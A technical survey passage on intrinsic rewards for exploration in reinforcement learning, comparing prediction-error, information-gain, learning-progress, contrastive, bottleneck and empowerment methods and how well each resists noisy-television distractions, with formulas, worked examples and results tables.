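The television experiment described earlier also comes from the large-scale study. One of the agent's actions changed the picture, so this is the remote-control case, in which inverse-model features offer little protection. The study therefore supports latent prediction error as a reward in mostly deterministic environments, but not where the agent can produce noise at will.

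### Other prediction targets

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not predict the future at all. A network f with fixed random weights converts each observation to a list of features, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them. The reward is

r_int = ‖f̂(o_{t+1}) − f(o_{t+1})‖²

Errors are small for observations like those the second network has trained on, so the reward measures novelty. Since the target depends only on the observation, it doesn't matter whether the agent could have predicted that observation. In the room-and-television example, the reward falls to zero once f̂ has learned all 32 possible observations, even though the next picture remains unpredictable. A screen of static rarely repeats a frame, so the agent can keep earning a reward by watching it unless f̂ generalises from one frame to the next.

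RND was, as far as its creators knew, the first method to beat the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state. It also used the game score as a reward. Aubret and colleagues list a score of 8,152 after 490 million steps, while other papers report 377 after 50 million and 524 after 100 million. RND is simple and adds little computation, but its best results required a lot of experience.

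EMI, another method in their survey, makes forward prediction easier by learning representations of both states and actions. Its encoders maximise the mutual information between the next state and the pair of current state and action, and between the action and the states before and after it. A simple linear model then predicts the next representation, and a separate error model handles transitions that are far from linear, such as a change of screen. After 50 million steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*, EMI scored 387, compared with 161 for the ICM and 377 for RND, a much simpler method than EMI.

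A latent world model with whitened contrastive features scored 2,276 after the same number of steps. Whitening makes features uncorrelated and equally variable across a batch, which prevents collapse much as redundancy reduction does. The contrastive loss makes distances between representations reflect how the environment changes over time. Aubret and colleagues tentatively attribute the high score to these more suitable features, although the scores come from different papers and the comparison is not controlled.

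BYOL-Explore (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of its own encoder. The same prediction error trains the encoder and serves as the reward. The method needs no inverse model or decoder, but because it rewards prediction error, noise that stays in the representation can still attract the agent.

### Information gain

Information gain rewards what an observation teaches the agent about how its environment works. Let θ be the parameters of the forward model. The agent keeps a probability distribution over θ, and the reward is the KL divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones:

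r_int = D_KL(p(θ | h, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h))

Its expected value is the mutual information between the next state and the parameters:

I(S′;θ | h, s, a) = H(S′ | h, s, a) − H(S′ | θ, h, s, a)

The first entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the correct parameters. Noise contributes to both, so it cancels when the second is subtracted from the first.

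Suppose the agent finds a coin and at first considers every bias equally likely. It expects to gain about 0.28 bits of information about the bias from the first flip. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it expects to gain only about 0.007 bits from the next flip, because it already knows that the coin is nearly fair. The surprisal of each flip is still about 1 bit, so prediction error stays high for pure noise even as information gain fades.

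Information gain is difficult to compute for a neural network with many parameters. *VIME*, an information-gain method, keeps a Gaussian distribution over each of the network's weights, which gives the KL divergence a simple formula. Aubret and colleagues note that researchers have shown its benefit only in simple environments and that the reward can take a lot of computation. Dynamic Bottleneck, the subject of the next section, applies information gain to a compressed representation.

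A KL divergence between beliefs measures information gain in this sense only if the beliefs are about the environment's rules. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) rewards a simulated vehicle for the KL divergence between its beliefs about the current latent state after and before each laser scan. In front of the eight-picture television, such a reward would be 3 bits at every step if the latent state included the picture. The agent would keep learning which picture was on the screen but nothing new about how the television works. Removing the bonus from *DREAMer-VXS* lowered its exploration score from 210 to 130. This is weak evidence for the bonus because it comes from one custom simulator, where exploring new areas also increased the extrinsic reward.

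### Disagreement between models

An ensemble offers a cheaper approximation of information gain. Several forward models f_1, …, f_n, typically with different starting weights, train on the agent's experience, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_int = Var_i[f_i(s, a)]

In unfamiliar places the models' predictions differ because little data constrains them. With enough data the predictions converge, even for noise. If the television's pictures are numbered 1 to 8 and each model is trained to minimize average squared error, all the models eventually predict 4.5. Their squared error still averages 5.25, but the variance between their predictions is zero.

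JDRX, another method in the 2022 survey, compares the models' full probability distributions over next states instead of single predictions. This is closer to information gain, which in an ensemble is the entropy of the models' combined distribution minus the average entropy of their separate distributions. Either version requires training several forward models, and noise can still attract the agent until those models converge.

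### Learning Progress Monitoring

Rewarding improvement in prediction is another way to cancel the effect of noise. Aubret and colleagues relate this improvement to information about the true model of the environment. The agent doesn't know the true model, but it can approximate it with its own model after further training. The reward is then how much surprisal falls from the earlier version of the agent's model to the later one. Schmidhuber's compression progress follows the same principle, but it requires evaluating two models on the agent's whole history.

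Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a cheaper method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It has two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. Let ε_t be the logarithm of the current mean squared error and g(o_t, a_t) the error model's prediction of the earlier log error. The reward is

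r_int = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

At each step, the agent acts, computes the prediction error ε_t, and adds ε_t, o_t and a_t to a short queue of recent entries. It also stores the transition in a larger buffer. Every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the buffer and the error model trains on the queue. The errors in the queue are computed with the dynamics model as it was before that update. The reward is zero until the queue is full.

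If an update reduces the squared error for a transition from 4 to 1, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on relative improvement, so reducing the error from 0.04 to 0.01 also gives 1.39. Once the model has learned the overall statistics of a screen of static, the error is about the same before and after each update, so the reward averages zero, though it may be slightly higher or lower for individual frames.

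LPM's networks take compressed features as input, but its dynamics model has to predict the whole uncompressed next image, including any noise. LPM's resistance to noise therefore comes from the reward rather than the encoder.

#### The link to information gain

Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the dynamics model's error on each transition with the error under one particular set of old parameters can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, so a saved copy of the old model would be an unreliable baseline. If the earlier error is instead averaged over all the parameters that the agent considered possible, the reward is at least IG/c, where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant. Under additional assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

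They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem proves only a lower bound, so a larger reward need not mean a larger gain. The theorem also averages over possible parameters, while the algorithm's error model averages over recent transitions for a single network. The proof supports the general idea but does not guarantee that the trained networks behave this way.

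#### Experiments

In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, one image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and temporarily gave higher rewards for one kind of transition. ETD, which rewards states that are far in time from those in memory, kept giving higher rewards for the random transitions.

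Hou and colleagues then tested exploration without extrinsic reward in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 possible states. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph instead of the camera image when it stood idle. Averaged over 10 runs, LPM visited the most states of any method in both versions, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the photographs. Without noise, ETD visited the most, with 1,276.

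They also used MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The noisy version has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of 100 position-and-speed regions each agent visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another bonus based on distances between states.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
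| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| ETD | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Forward-model error with inverse-model features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

The bottom row shows the type of reward ICM uses. It was nearly the best reward without noise but the worst when an action could produce noise, which fits the remote-control argument. LPM lost the least coverage, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between runs. Four other rewards did better than LPM without noise, possibly because the car's movements are easy to learn, so the model soon stops improving and LPM's reward fades before the agent has been everywhere.

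Hou and colleagues combined LPM with the game score on six Atari games, and it did best in four. When they added idle actions that displayed random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME scored highest in *Space Invaders* without the photographs but scored nothing with them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. LPM's reward had been declining but rose sharply when the agent entered a new area, as a measure of learning progress should.

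### C-TeC

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) present C-TeC, a method that rewards an agent for actions whose consequences its representations predict poorly. They report that noise does not harm the method, although rewarding poor prediction can attract agents to unpredictable noise, such as a television showing random images.

#### How the reward works

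C-TeC uses one encoder, φ, to represent the current state and action, and another, ψ, to represent a future state. To choose the future state s_f, the algorithm moves Δ steps ahead in a stored trajectory, where Δ has probability (1 − γ)γ^Δ. With γ = 0.99, s_f is 99 steps ahead on average.

Both encoders train with the InfoNCE loss to pick out the true future of each state and action from a batch. The score is the negative distance between the two representations, after scaling each to length 1. The reward is the distance itself:

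r_int = ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_f)‖

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on this reward. Training the encoders brings true pairs closer together, while the policy is rewarded for reaching pairs that are still far apart. Unlike a forward model, C-TeC does not generate a prediction of the future state.

#### Why independent noise earns no extra reward

Mohamed and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the score equals the logarithm of p(s_f | s, a) / p(s_f). The expected reward is then

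−D_KL(p(s_f | s, a) ‖ p(s_f)) = H(S_f | s, a) + E[log p(s_f)]

They call the first term on the right-hand side "surprise" and the second "familiarity". The reward is highest when the future is uncertain but consists of states the agent has often seen. The familiarity term cancels the noise, and prediction error has no such term.

Suppose an agent has spent equal time in four rooms, one of which has the eight-picture television, and the future state is the next state. The table compares surprisal under a fully trained forward model with C-TeC's ideal reward. In the last two rows, the television's picture changes only when the agent presses a button.

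| Agent's choice | Surprisal, bits | C-TeC's ideal reward, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in a room without a television | 0 | −2 |
| Watch a television that changes by itself | 3 | −2 |
| Leave the picture unchanged | 0 | −5 |
| Press the button | 3 | −2 |

The television adds 3 bits of surprise, but each combination of room and picture is eight times rarer than a plain room, which lowers the familiarity term by 3 bits. The ideal reward for watching is therefore the same as for staying in any other room. With the button, the agent does better to press it than to leave the picture alone, but it still has no reason to prefer this room to the others.

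The encoders can also ignore independent noise. A picture that changes at random at every step does not help to identify the true future, so encoding it does not reduce the loss. Persistent noise under the agent's control is a harder test. If a picture stays until the agent presses a button, it is likely to appear in the near future too, so encoding it helps to identify that future.

#### Where does the exploration come from?

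The ideal reward explains the resistance to noise better than it explains exploration. If the future state is certain, the ideal reward is log p(s_f), the opposite of a code-length reward, so it is highest for the state the agent has visited most.

An appendix to the paper also explains the reward as the contrastive loss minus a term that approximates log p(s), where p(s) is the density of the current state among the agent's past states. Subtracting this term adds a novelty bonus of about −log p(s). The density is measured in the learned representation, so noise that the encoders discard does not make a state look new.

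The InfoNCE loss alone does not determine which account is right, because adding the same number to every score for a given state and action changes the reward but not the loss. An extra penalty partly constrains these numbers in the robot experiments, but its weight is zero in those on the survival game Craftax-Classic.

Other tests show that the ideal formula is incomplete. Exploration became much worse when Mohamed and colleagues replaced the two encoders with a single network that scored the state, action and future together, and when they did not scale the representations to length 1. Neither change should matter if the ideal formula were the whole explanation.

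#### Experiments

Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC without extrinsic reward on a four-legged robot and a humanoid in mazes, and on a robot arm that could move a cube between bins. They counted the distinct positions that each robot, or the cube, reached. The comparison method in the last column, from 2015, rewards prediction error.

| Environment | C-TeC, 50 million steps | C-TeC, 500 million steps | Prediction error |
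|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 1,916 ± 430 | 2,500 ± 300 | 849 ± 63 |
| Humanoid | 143 ± 34 | 230 ± 40 | 31 ± 8 |
| Robot arm | 40,000 ± 14,000 | 135,000 ± 10,000 | 35,000 ± 3,170 |

C-TeC also covered more positions than RND, the ICM and APT over five runs. With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over a wall, which it did not learn with any of the other methods. In Craftax-Classic, where the player gathers resources and makes tools, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, the ICM and a count-based bonus.

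C-TeC's results against ETD were mixed. The two methods performed similarly with the four-legged robot. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more, and ETD did better with the robot arm. C-TeC did much better in Crafter, a similar survival game. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because C-TeC rewards reaching states with many possible futures, while ETD rewards reaching states far from those already visited. In a small tree-shaped environment, the C-TeC agent tended to wait at a junction, whereas the ETD agent went to the deepest point and tried to stay there.

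There is much less evidence on noise. In a 256 × 256 grid world with a region of randomly changing colours, C-TeC eventually covered every state, which shows that the noise did not trap the agent. But Mohamed and colleagues compared its coverage only with the maximum possible, so the test does not show whether another reward would have done just as well. They did not report a test with a picture that persists until the agent changes it. In the robot and Craftax-Classic experiments, the agent received lists of state variables instead of camera images, and they leave images and partly hidden states to future work.

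## Can an information bottleneck keep sensor noise out of the reward?

LPM and C-TeC limit the effect of noise in how they calculate the reward. An information bottleneck can instead remove the noise from the representation, before the agent calculates any reward. Curiosity-Bottleneck does this by predicting the extrinsic return, so it needs a task. Predicting the next step needs no task, and in the room-and-television example it favours keeping only information about the room. Drop-Bottleneck, Dynamic Bottleneck and the sequential information bottleneck all compress while predicting the next step, but they calculate quite different rewards from the compressed representation.

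### Drop-Bottleneck

*Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) limits information by dropping whole features, whereas most bottlenecks add Gaussian noise to every feature. An encoder turns an observation into features X_1, …, X_d, and training adjusts a separate drop probability p_i for each feature X_i. To produce the representation Z, the method sets each X_i to zero with probability p_i and otherwise keeps it.

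This gives the compression cost a simple form. Dropping a feature leaves its full uncertainty H(X_i), and keeping it leaves none, so on average Z carries H(X_i)(1 − p_i) bits about that feature. The total cost is

Σ H(X_i)(1 − p_i)

Suppose one feature encodes the room, with an entropy of 2 bits, and another encodes the television picture, with an entropy of 3 bits. If their drop probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.1 bits. If both features were always kept, the penalty would be 5 bits.

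The sum is an upper bound on I(Z;X), because it counts information shared between features more than once. Two features that both encode the room would add 4 bits to the sum, although together they carry only 2. Because the duplicate adds to the penalty, training favors dropping it.

The penalty acts only on the drop probabilities. The algorithm estimates each entropy from a 32-bin histogram and treats it as a constant, so the encoder cannot reduce the penalty by rearranging its features, as it can in a variational bottleneck with a fixed reference distribution. The encoder learns only from the prediction part of the objective, where X is the features of the next observation and the target Y is the compressed representation of the current one. The algorithm estimates the mutual information between X and Y by training a discriminator network T to give high scores to successive representations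 and low scores to mismatched ones. This objective does not use the action.

#### The deterministic version

Random dropping would make a novelty reward fluctuate, because the same observation would get a different representation each time. So when the method calculates rewards, it keeps every feature with a drop probability below 0.5 and drops the rest. In the example, it always keeps the room and drops the picture.

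A variational bottleneck is harder to make deterministic than Drop-Bottleneck because its Gaussian noise hides the unwanted information. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs partly covered by handwritten digits. They trained an encoder to classify the photographs, froze it, and then trained a second classifier to read the digits from its output. With enough compression, both bottlenecks raised the second classifier's error to about 90%, which is chance level for ten digits. The digits mostly stayed hidden in Drop-Bottleneck's deterministic representation, but removing the noise from the variational bottleneck made them readable again unless compression was already strong enough to harm photograph classification.

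#### A reward from memory

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory and adds the representation of every observation it makes. The reward for a new observation o_t is the average, over all stored observations o_j, of

g(o_t, o_j) + g(o_j, o_t), where g(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−T(x, y)))

The two terms are large when the discriminator rates o_t as unlikely to come directly before or after o_j. A pair that T scores at 3 in both orders contributes about 0.10, while a pair scored at −3 in both orders contributes about 6.10.

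Suppose the agent has spent 90 steps in one room and 10 in another, and T gives a score of 3 to pairs from the same room and −3 to pairs from different rooms. The reward is then about 0.70 for another observation of the first room and about 5.50 for another observation of the second. The reward therefore works like a count of visits within the episode, where the discriminator determines which observations count as the same place. A new television picture does not affect the reward if the encoder gives high drop probabilities to the features that represent the picture.

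#### Results in mazes

In the experiments, the agent received this reward plus an extrinsic reward for reaching a goal. A television filled the lower right quarter of every image, in one of three settings. In "Image Action", one of the agent's actions switched the screen to one of 30 animal pictures, chosen at random. In "Noise", the screen showed a new random pattern at every step. In "Noise Action", the pattern changed only when the agent took a particular action.

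The table shows average returns in the hardest versions of VizDoom and DMLab, both labelled "Very Sparse". VizDoom has a fixed maze, and the agent starts far from the goal. DMLab generates a new maze for every episode, and the agent has to reach the goal as often as possible. Episodic curiosity, one of the comparison methods, rewards observations that seem hard to reach from those in memory. The paper treats the oracle method as an upper limit.

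| Intrinsic reward | VizDoom: Image Action | VizDoom: Noise | VizDoom: Noise Action | DMLab: Image Action | DMLab: Noise | DMLab: Noise Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| ICM | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Episodic curiosity | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Memory reward with variational bottleneck | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 22.3 |
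| Memory reward with Drop-Bottleneck | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Oracle | – | – | – | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Drop-Bottleneck did better than every method except the oracle, which was 6 to 9 points ahead in DMLab. The VizDoom averages cover 10 runs and the DMLab averages 30. The DMLab scores of the first three methods come from an earlier paper, not from new runs under identical conditions.

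An intrinsic reward that responds to noise can make an agent perform worse. In an easier version of the VizDoom maze, where the agent started near the goal, it scored 1.00 in all three settings without any intrinsic reward. Adding episodic curiosity lowered the score to between 0.71 and 0.81, while adding Drop-Bottleneck left it at 1.00.

The comparison with the variational bottleneck isolates the type of compression, because the memory and the form of the reward stay the same. A further test removes compression altogether. In DMLab, the same agent without feature dropping scored 33.0 with no television and 10.3 to 14.9 with one, a loss of 55% to 69%. With dropping, it scored 42.7 with no television and 26.9 to 29.1 with one, a loss of 32% to 37%. This is strong evidence that the memory alone does not account for the resistance to noise. Dropping features also helped without a television,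 perhaps because ordinary maze images contain details that do not matter for navigation.

In the "Image Action" and "Noise Action" settings, the picture stays the same between switches, so successive observations share it and the objective somewhat favors an encoder that keeps it. Drop-Bottleneck scores slightly lower in these two settings than in "Noise", but so do most other methods, including the DMLab agent with no intrinsic reward.

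### Dynamic Bottleneck

Dynamic Bottleneck, by Bai and colleagues, takes the action into account. Let e_t be an encoder's output for the current observation. A second network turns e_t and the action a_t into a noisy representation z_t with 128 features. Training minimises

−I(Z_t;E_{t+1}) + α I(Z_t;{E_t,A_t})

so that z_t keeps what helps to predict the next encoded observation and little else.

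The loss combines a prediction term, an InfoNCE term and the usual KL penalty with a standard Gaussian reference. For the prediction term, a decoder predicts e_{t+1}, which a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces. The InfoNCE term has 2,048 candidates, so its estimate of the mutual information cannot exceed 11 bits. When the researchers removed both the slowly updated copy and the InfoNCE term, the encoder collapsed to uninformative outputs.

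#### From information gain to code length

The reward begins as the square root of information gain:

r = √I(Θ; e_t, a_t, E_{t+1} | past data)

where Θ stands for the model's parameters. Computing it exactly requires a probability distribution over Θ, and the trained network has only one set of parameters.

Bai and colleagues make three substitutions to get around this. They measure the information in the representation z_t instead of the whole transition, replace the average prediction of all plausible models with a standard Gaussian, and use the one trained network in place of a distribution over networks. The resulting reward is

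r_int = √D_KL(p(z_t | e_t, a_t) ‖ N(0, I))

This reward is the square root of a code length, much like the rewards in Variational State Encoding and Curiosity-Bottleneck. A representation that takes 4 nats to encode gives a reward of 2, no matter how often the agent has produced it.

The substitutions remove the reason information gain fades. With only one possible set of parameters, there would be nothing left to learn about Θ, so the true information gain would be zero. The calculated reward is positive only because the Gaussian replaces the models' average prediction. The step from the transition to z_t is also doubtful. It relies on the data processing inequality, which requires a mapping that doesn't depend on Θ, but the weights of the network that produces z_t are part of Θ. The reward is therefore easier to defend as the code length of a noise-filtered representation than as an estimate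 of information gain. It could also be low for an unfamiliar observation whose code lies near the reference.

#### The link to provably efficient bonuses

A guarantee similar to the one for count bonuses in small environments holds in linear environments, where the agent adds an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bonus to the estimated value of each action. This bonus grows with the agent's uncertainty about the action. Bai and colleagues prove that the square root of information gain is between 0.71 and 1 times a fixed multiple of the bonus.

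The proof treats prediction as linear regression. It assumes that z_t is a linear function of known features of the state and action, that the weights have a Gaussian prior, and that the prediction error is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. If the environment is small enough to list every state, the information gained by trying an action once more is

(c/2) log(1 + 1/(N + λ))

where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, c is the number of predicted features, and λ is a positive constant that comes from the prior. For c = 1 and λ = 1, the square root is 0.59 before the first attempt and 0.07 after 99 attempts. For large N, the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, like a count bonus.

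This analysis covers only the prediction term of the loss, not the InfoNCE term or compression. It also concerns exact information gain, whereas the Atari agent's reward formula contains no count. The theorem gives a reason to use information gain as a reward, but it guarantees nothing about the trained agent.

#### Results with noise

To test robustness, Bai and colleagues repeated their comparison on 18 Atari games, still without extrinsic reward, with three kinds of disturbance. They covered parts of the image with boxes of random noise, added noise to every pixel, or made the game repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. Dynamic Bottleneck outperformed the ICM, ensemble disagreement and Curiosity-Bottleneck in 17 games with the boxes, 15 with the pixel noise and 15 with the repeated actions.

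The pixel noise had little effect on any method, so the boxes are the more informative test. They also show a limit of compression, because no encoder can recover information that a box has covered. In *Breakout*, a box can hide the small ball, and the agents learned very little.

A method can score highest in this group and still learn little. Even without noise, Dynamic Bottleneck scored about the same as random play in *Solaris*, *Centipede* and *Time Pilot*. All the methods scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the Dynamic Bottleneck agent learned to get halfway through the first room.

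Bai and colleagues also compared Dynamic Bottleneck, which learns its encoder, with their reimplementation of the RE3 reward, which uses an untrained random encoder. They trained agents on selected Atari games without extrinsic reward. The RE3 agent did reasonably well on clean images but much worse with the boxes, whereas the Dynamic Bottleneck agent still did well with them. This would be expected if a random encoder lets noise through, but the two methods also calculate different rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

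The researchers tested how much compression matters in one game, *Alien*. Removing the KL penalty made little difference with clean images but harmed performance with the boxes. Even without the penalty, the amount of information in the representation rose and then fell, so the network compressed somewhat by itself, but not enough to handle the noise. Removing the decoder's prediction term harmed performance with and without the boxes. One game with three runs is weak evidence, though the result agrees with the Drop-Bottleneck test.

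### The sequential information bottleneck

Drop-Bottleneck and Dynamic Bottleneck charge for the information retained at each step separately. You, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Sequential Information Bottleneck for Robust Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose compressing a whole sequence instead. Their method, SIBE, encodes each observation as c_t and then draws a noisy representation z_t. The objective is to minimise

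α I(C_1, C_2, …; Z_1, Z_2, …) − I(Z_1;Z_2;…)

The compression term measures how much information the whole sequence of representations retains about the encoded observations. The other term measures how strongly the representations depend on one another over time, so the sequence serves as its own target.

Suppose an agent watches the television for 100 steps without leaving the room. A bottleneck that penalizes information at each step separately counts 200 bits for the room and 300 for the picture. One that penalizes information over the whole sequence counts only 2 bits for the room, because it never changes, but still counts 300 for the picture. Sequential compression therefore reduces the penalty for keeping lasting information but not for keeping noise.

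In practice, SIBE achieves this with a reference distribution that it learns. A transition model q predicts the next representation, and the penalty is

D_KL(p(z_{t+1} | c_{t+1}) ‖ q(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t))

The bottleneck only slightly penalizes information that the model could already predict. An InfoNCE loss trains the representations to be predictable by having the model pick out the true z_{t+1} from a batch, given z_t and a_t.

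The resulting sum of predictive information over single transitions can exceed the information shared across the whole sequence, although You et al. present it as a lower bound. Suppose each action takes the agent straight to one of four rooms, and the agent chooses at random. Successive rooms then share no information, but the action determines the next room, so every transition adds 2 bits to the sum. The loss therefore also encourages representations that reflect the effects of actions, which is useful for an agent but differs from the stated objective.

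Both parts of the loss apply to single transitions, so sequences matter only through how the batch is put together. In three tasks, batches that contained at least two consecutive transitions from the same run worked better than batches of separate transitions. The researchers also tried twice as many separate transitions, to check that the amount of data did not explain the gain. Consecutive transitions may help because they supply false candidates that are harder to tell from the true one.

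#### The reward

SIBE gives the agent an intrinsic reward in addition to the extrinsic one, equal to the transition's InfoNCE loss multiplied by 0.001. You et al. interpret a high loss as a sign that the next representation is hard to predict and therefore new.

The loss also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose the encoder keeps only the room, the model predicts the room perfectly, and there are 256 candidates. If 64 of them show the correct room, the model cannot distinguish the true one from the other 63, so the loss is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If only 16 show it, the loss is 4 bits. A perfect model therefore gives a higher reward for a common room than for a rare one, so any preference for new places has to come from the model's errors while it is still learning. With ideal scores, the expected reward before the scaling equals C-TeC's ideal reward plus a constant.

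#### Results with noise and video

The experiments used six DM Control tasks with camera images whose background was plain, white noise, or video of natural scenes. All the agents received extrinsic reward. One comparison method, Plan2Explore, rewards disagreement between forward models. The table gives scores after 500,000 steps for three of the tasks, averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

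| Task and background | SIBE | Dynamic Bottleneck | Proto-RL | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup Catch, noise | 966 ± 2 | 602 ± 187 | 926 ± 8 | 951 ± 10 |
| Cartpole Swingup-sparse, noise | 750 ± 13 | 503 ± 119 | 595 ± 73 | 625 ± 41 |
| Reacher Easy, noise | 959 ± 17 | 945 ± 18 | 954 ± 18 | 951 ± 7 |
| Ball-in-cup Catch, video | 954 ± 6 | 896 ± 20 | 746 ± 63 | 198 ± 177 |
| Cartpole Swingup-sparse, video | 169 ± 54 | 1 ± 1 | 46 ± 7 | 0 ± 0 |
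| Reacher Easy, video | 387 ± 48 | 396 ± 70 | 283 ± 45 | 529 ± 196 |

SIBE had the highest average score in all six tasks with white noise and in five of the six with video. Some of its leads were negligible. For example, all four methods scored about 950 in Reacher Easy with white noise. Video was harder than white noise, especially for Plan2Explore.

Removing either the compression penalty or the intrinsic reward generally made SIBE worse on the three sparse-reward tasks tested. Compression mattered most with distracting backgrounds. But the loss also trains the policy's image encoder, so SIBE's lead over other methods may come partly from better input to the policy rather than better exploration. The encoder is also not task-independent, because learning to estimate the extrinsic return trains it too.

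### Do the noise tests measure the same thing?

The experiments differ in several ways that affect what a good score means:

| | Drop-Bottleneck | Dynamic Bottleneck | SIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Television in a quarter of the image | Boxes, pixel noise or repeated actions | White noise or video in the background |
| Can an action trigger new noise? | Yes, in two of three settings | No | No |
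| Extrinsic reward during training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy's input | Noisy image | Noisy image | Encoder output before the bottleneck |
| Weight of compression | 0.001/128 | 0.1 or 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Test without compression | DMLab | *Alien* | Three tasks |

Noise that appears regardless of the agent's actions can hide the differences between places, but it gives the agent little reason to prefer one action over another. Only the Drop-Bottleneck experiments include a television with a remote control, which can also attract the agent.

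The policy can still receive noisy input even if the bottleneck keeps noise out of the reward. In the Drop-Bottleneck and Dynamic Bottleneck experiments, the policy still acted on the noisy observations. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the remaining loss in performance, and they propose applying their bottleneck to the policy as well. SIBE's policy uses the encoder's output c_t instead of the compressed z_t, so some noise can still reach it.

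Researchers still choose the weight on compression by trial and error. Kim et al. tuned it separately for Drop-Bottleneck and for the variational bottleneck, whose weight was half as large. Bai et al. list two values that differ by a factor of 100. You et al. used one value for all six tasks, which suggests that SIBE may need less tuning, at least within one family of environments. If a designer chooses the weight by comparing extrinsic returns, the task influences the encoder even when the loss has no task-specific term.

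### Later comparisons

SIBE outperformed Dynamic Bottleneck in most tasks when You and colleagues later compared the two directly. However, they had to combine Dynamic Bottleneck with a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and tested it on continuous control instead of Atari games. Neither they nor Bai and colleagues tested Drop-Bottleneck, so its relative strength is unclear. Bai and colleagues also tried Tao and colleagues' novelty search on Atari and found it ineffective, but they lacked the detailed settings for those games.

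More recent work does not settle whether compression is the best defence against noise. In 2025, Hou and colleagues described exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open problem. They compared LPM, which rewards learning progress, with six other methods, but not with any of these three bottlenecks, so their results do not show whether it works better than compression.

The noise tests in *CIG* (2026) are more demanding in one respect, because part of the image changes unpredictably when the agent takes a particular action. In a puzzle with buttons that switch on and off, pressing the centre button changes the colours at random, but the agent needs that button to explore the puzzle's configurations. It cannot escape the noise by avoiding the button, so the encoder or the reward has to separate the button's useful effect from its random one.

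## Can an agent be rewarded for its influence over compressed states?

Novelty and prediction error depend on what an agent has already experienced. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, depends on what the agent could bring about next. It is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions A and the state S′ that follows it, starting from the current state s:

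E(s) = max_ω I(A;S′ | s) = max_ω [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here ω is a probability distribution over action sequences. In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later states. The capacity is high when many outcomes are possible and the agent's actions determine which one occurs, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes as variety and controllability. The distribution ω is used only to measure empowerment. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy to reach states where empowerment is high.

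Unlike most intrinsic rewards, true empowerment is a fixed function of the environment, although the agent's estimate of it changes during training. A junction with four exits is as empowering on the thousandth visit as on the first, and a dead end has little empowerment even if the agent has never seen it. A count bonus would be larger at the unvisited dead end than at the familiar junction.

### Counting the outcomes within reach

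In a deterministic environment, the action sequence fixes the outcome, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. For example, four actions give log₂ 4 = 2 bits if they lead to four different states, but only 1 bit if they lead to two.

An agent that measures empowerment on compressed representations counts distinct codes instead of distinct states. Suppose four actions lead to four rooms, but the encoder gives the two left rooms one code and the two right rooms another. Measured empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, although the world has not changed. If the encoder gives all four rooms the same code, the agent appears to have no influence.

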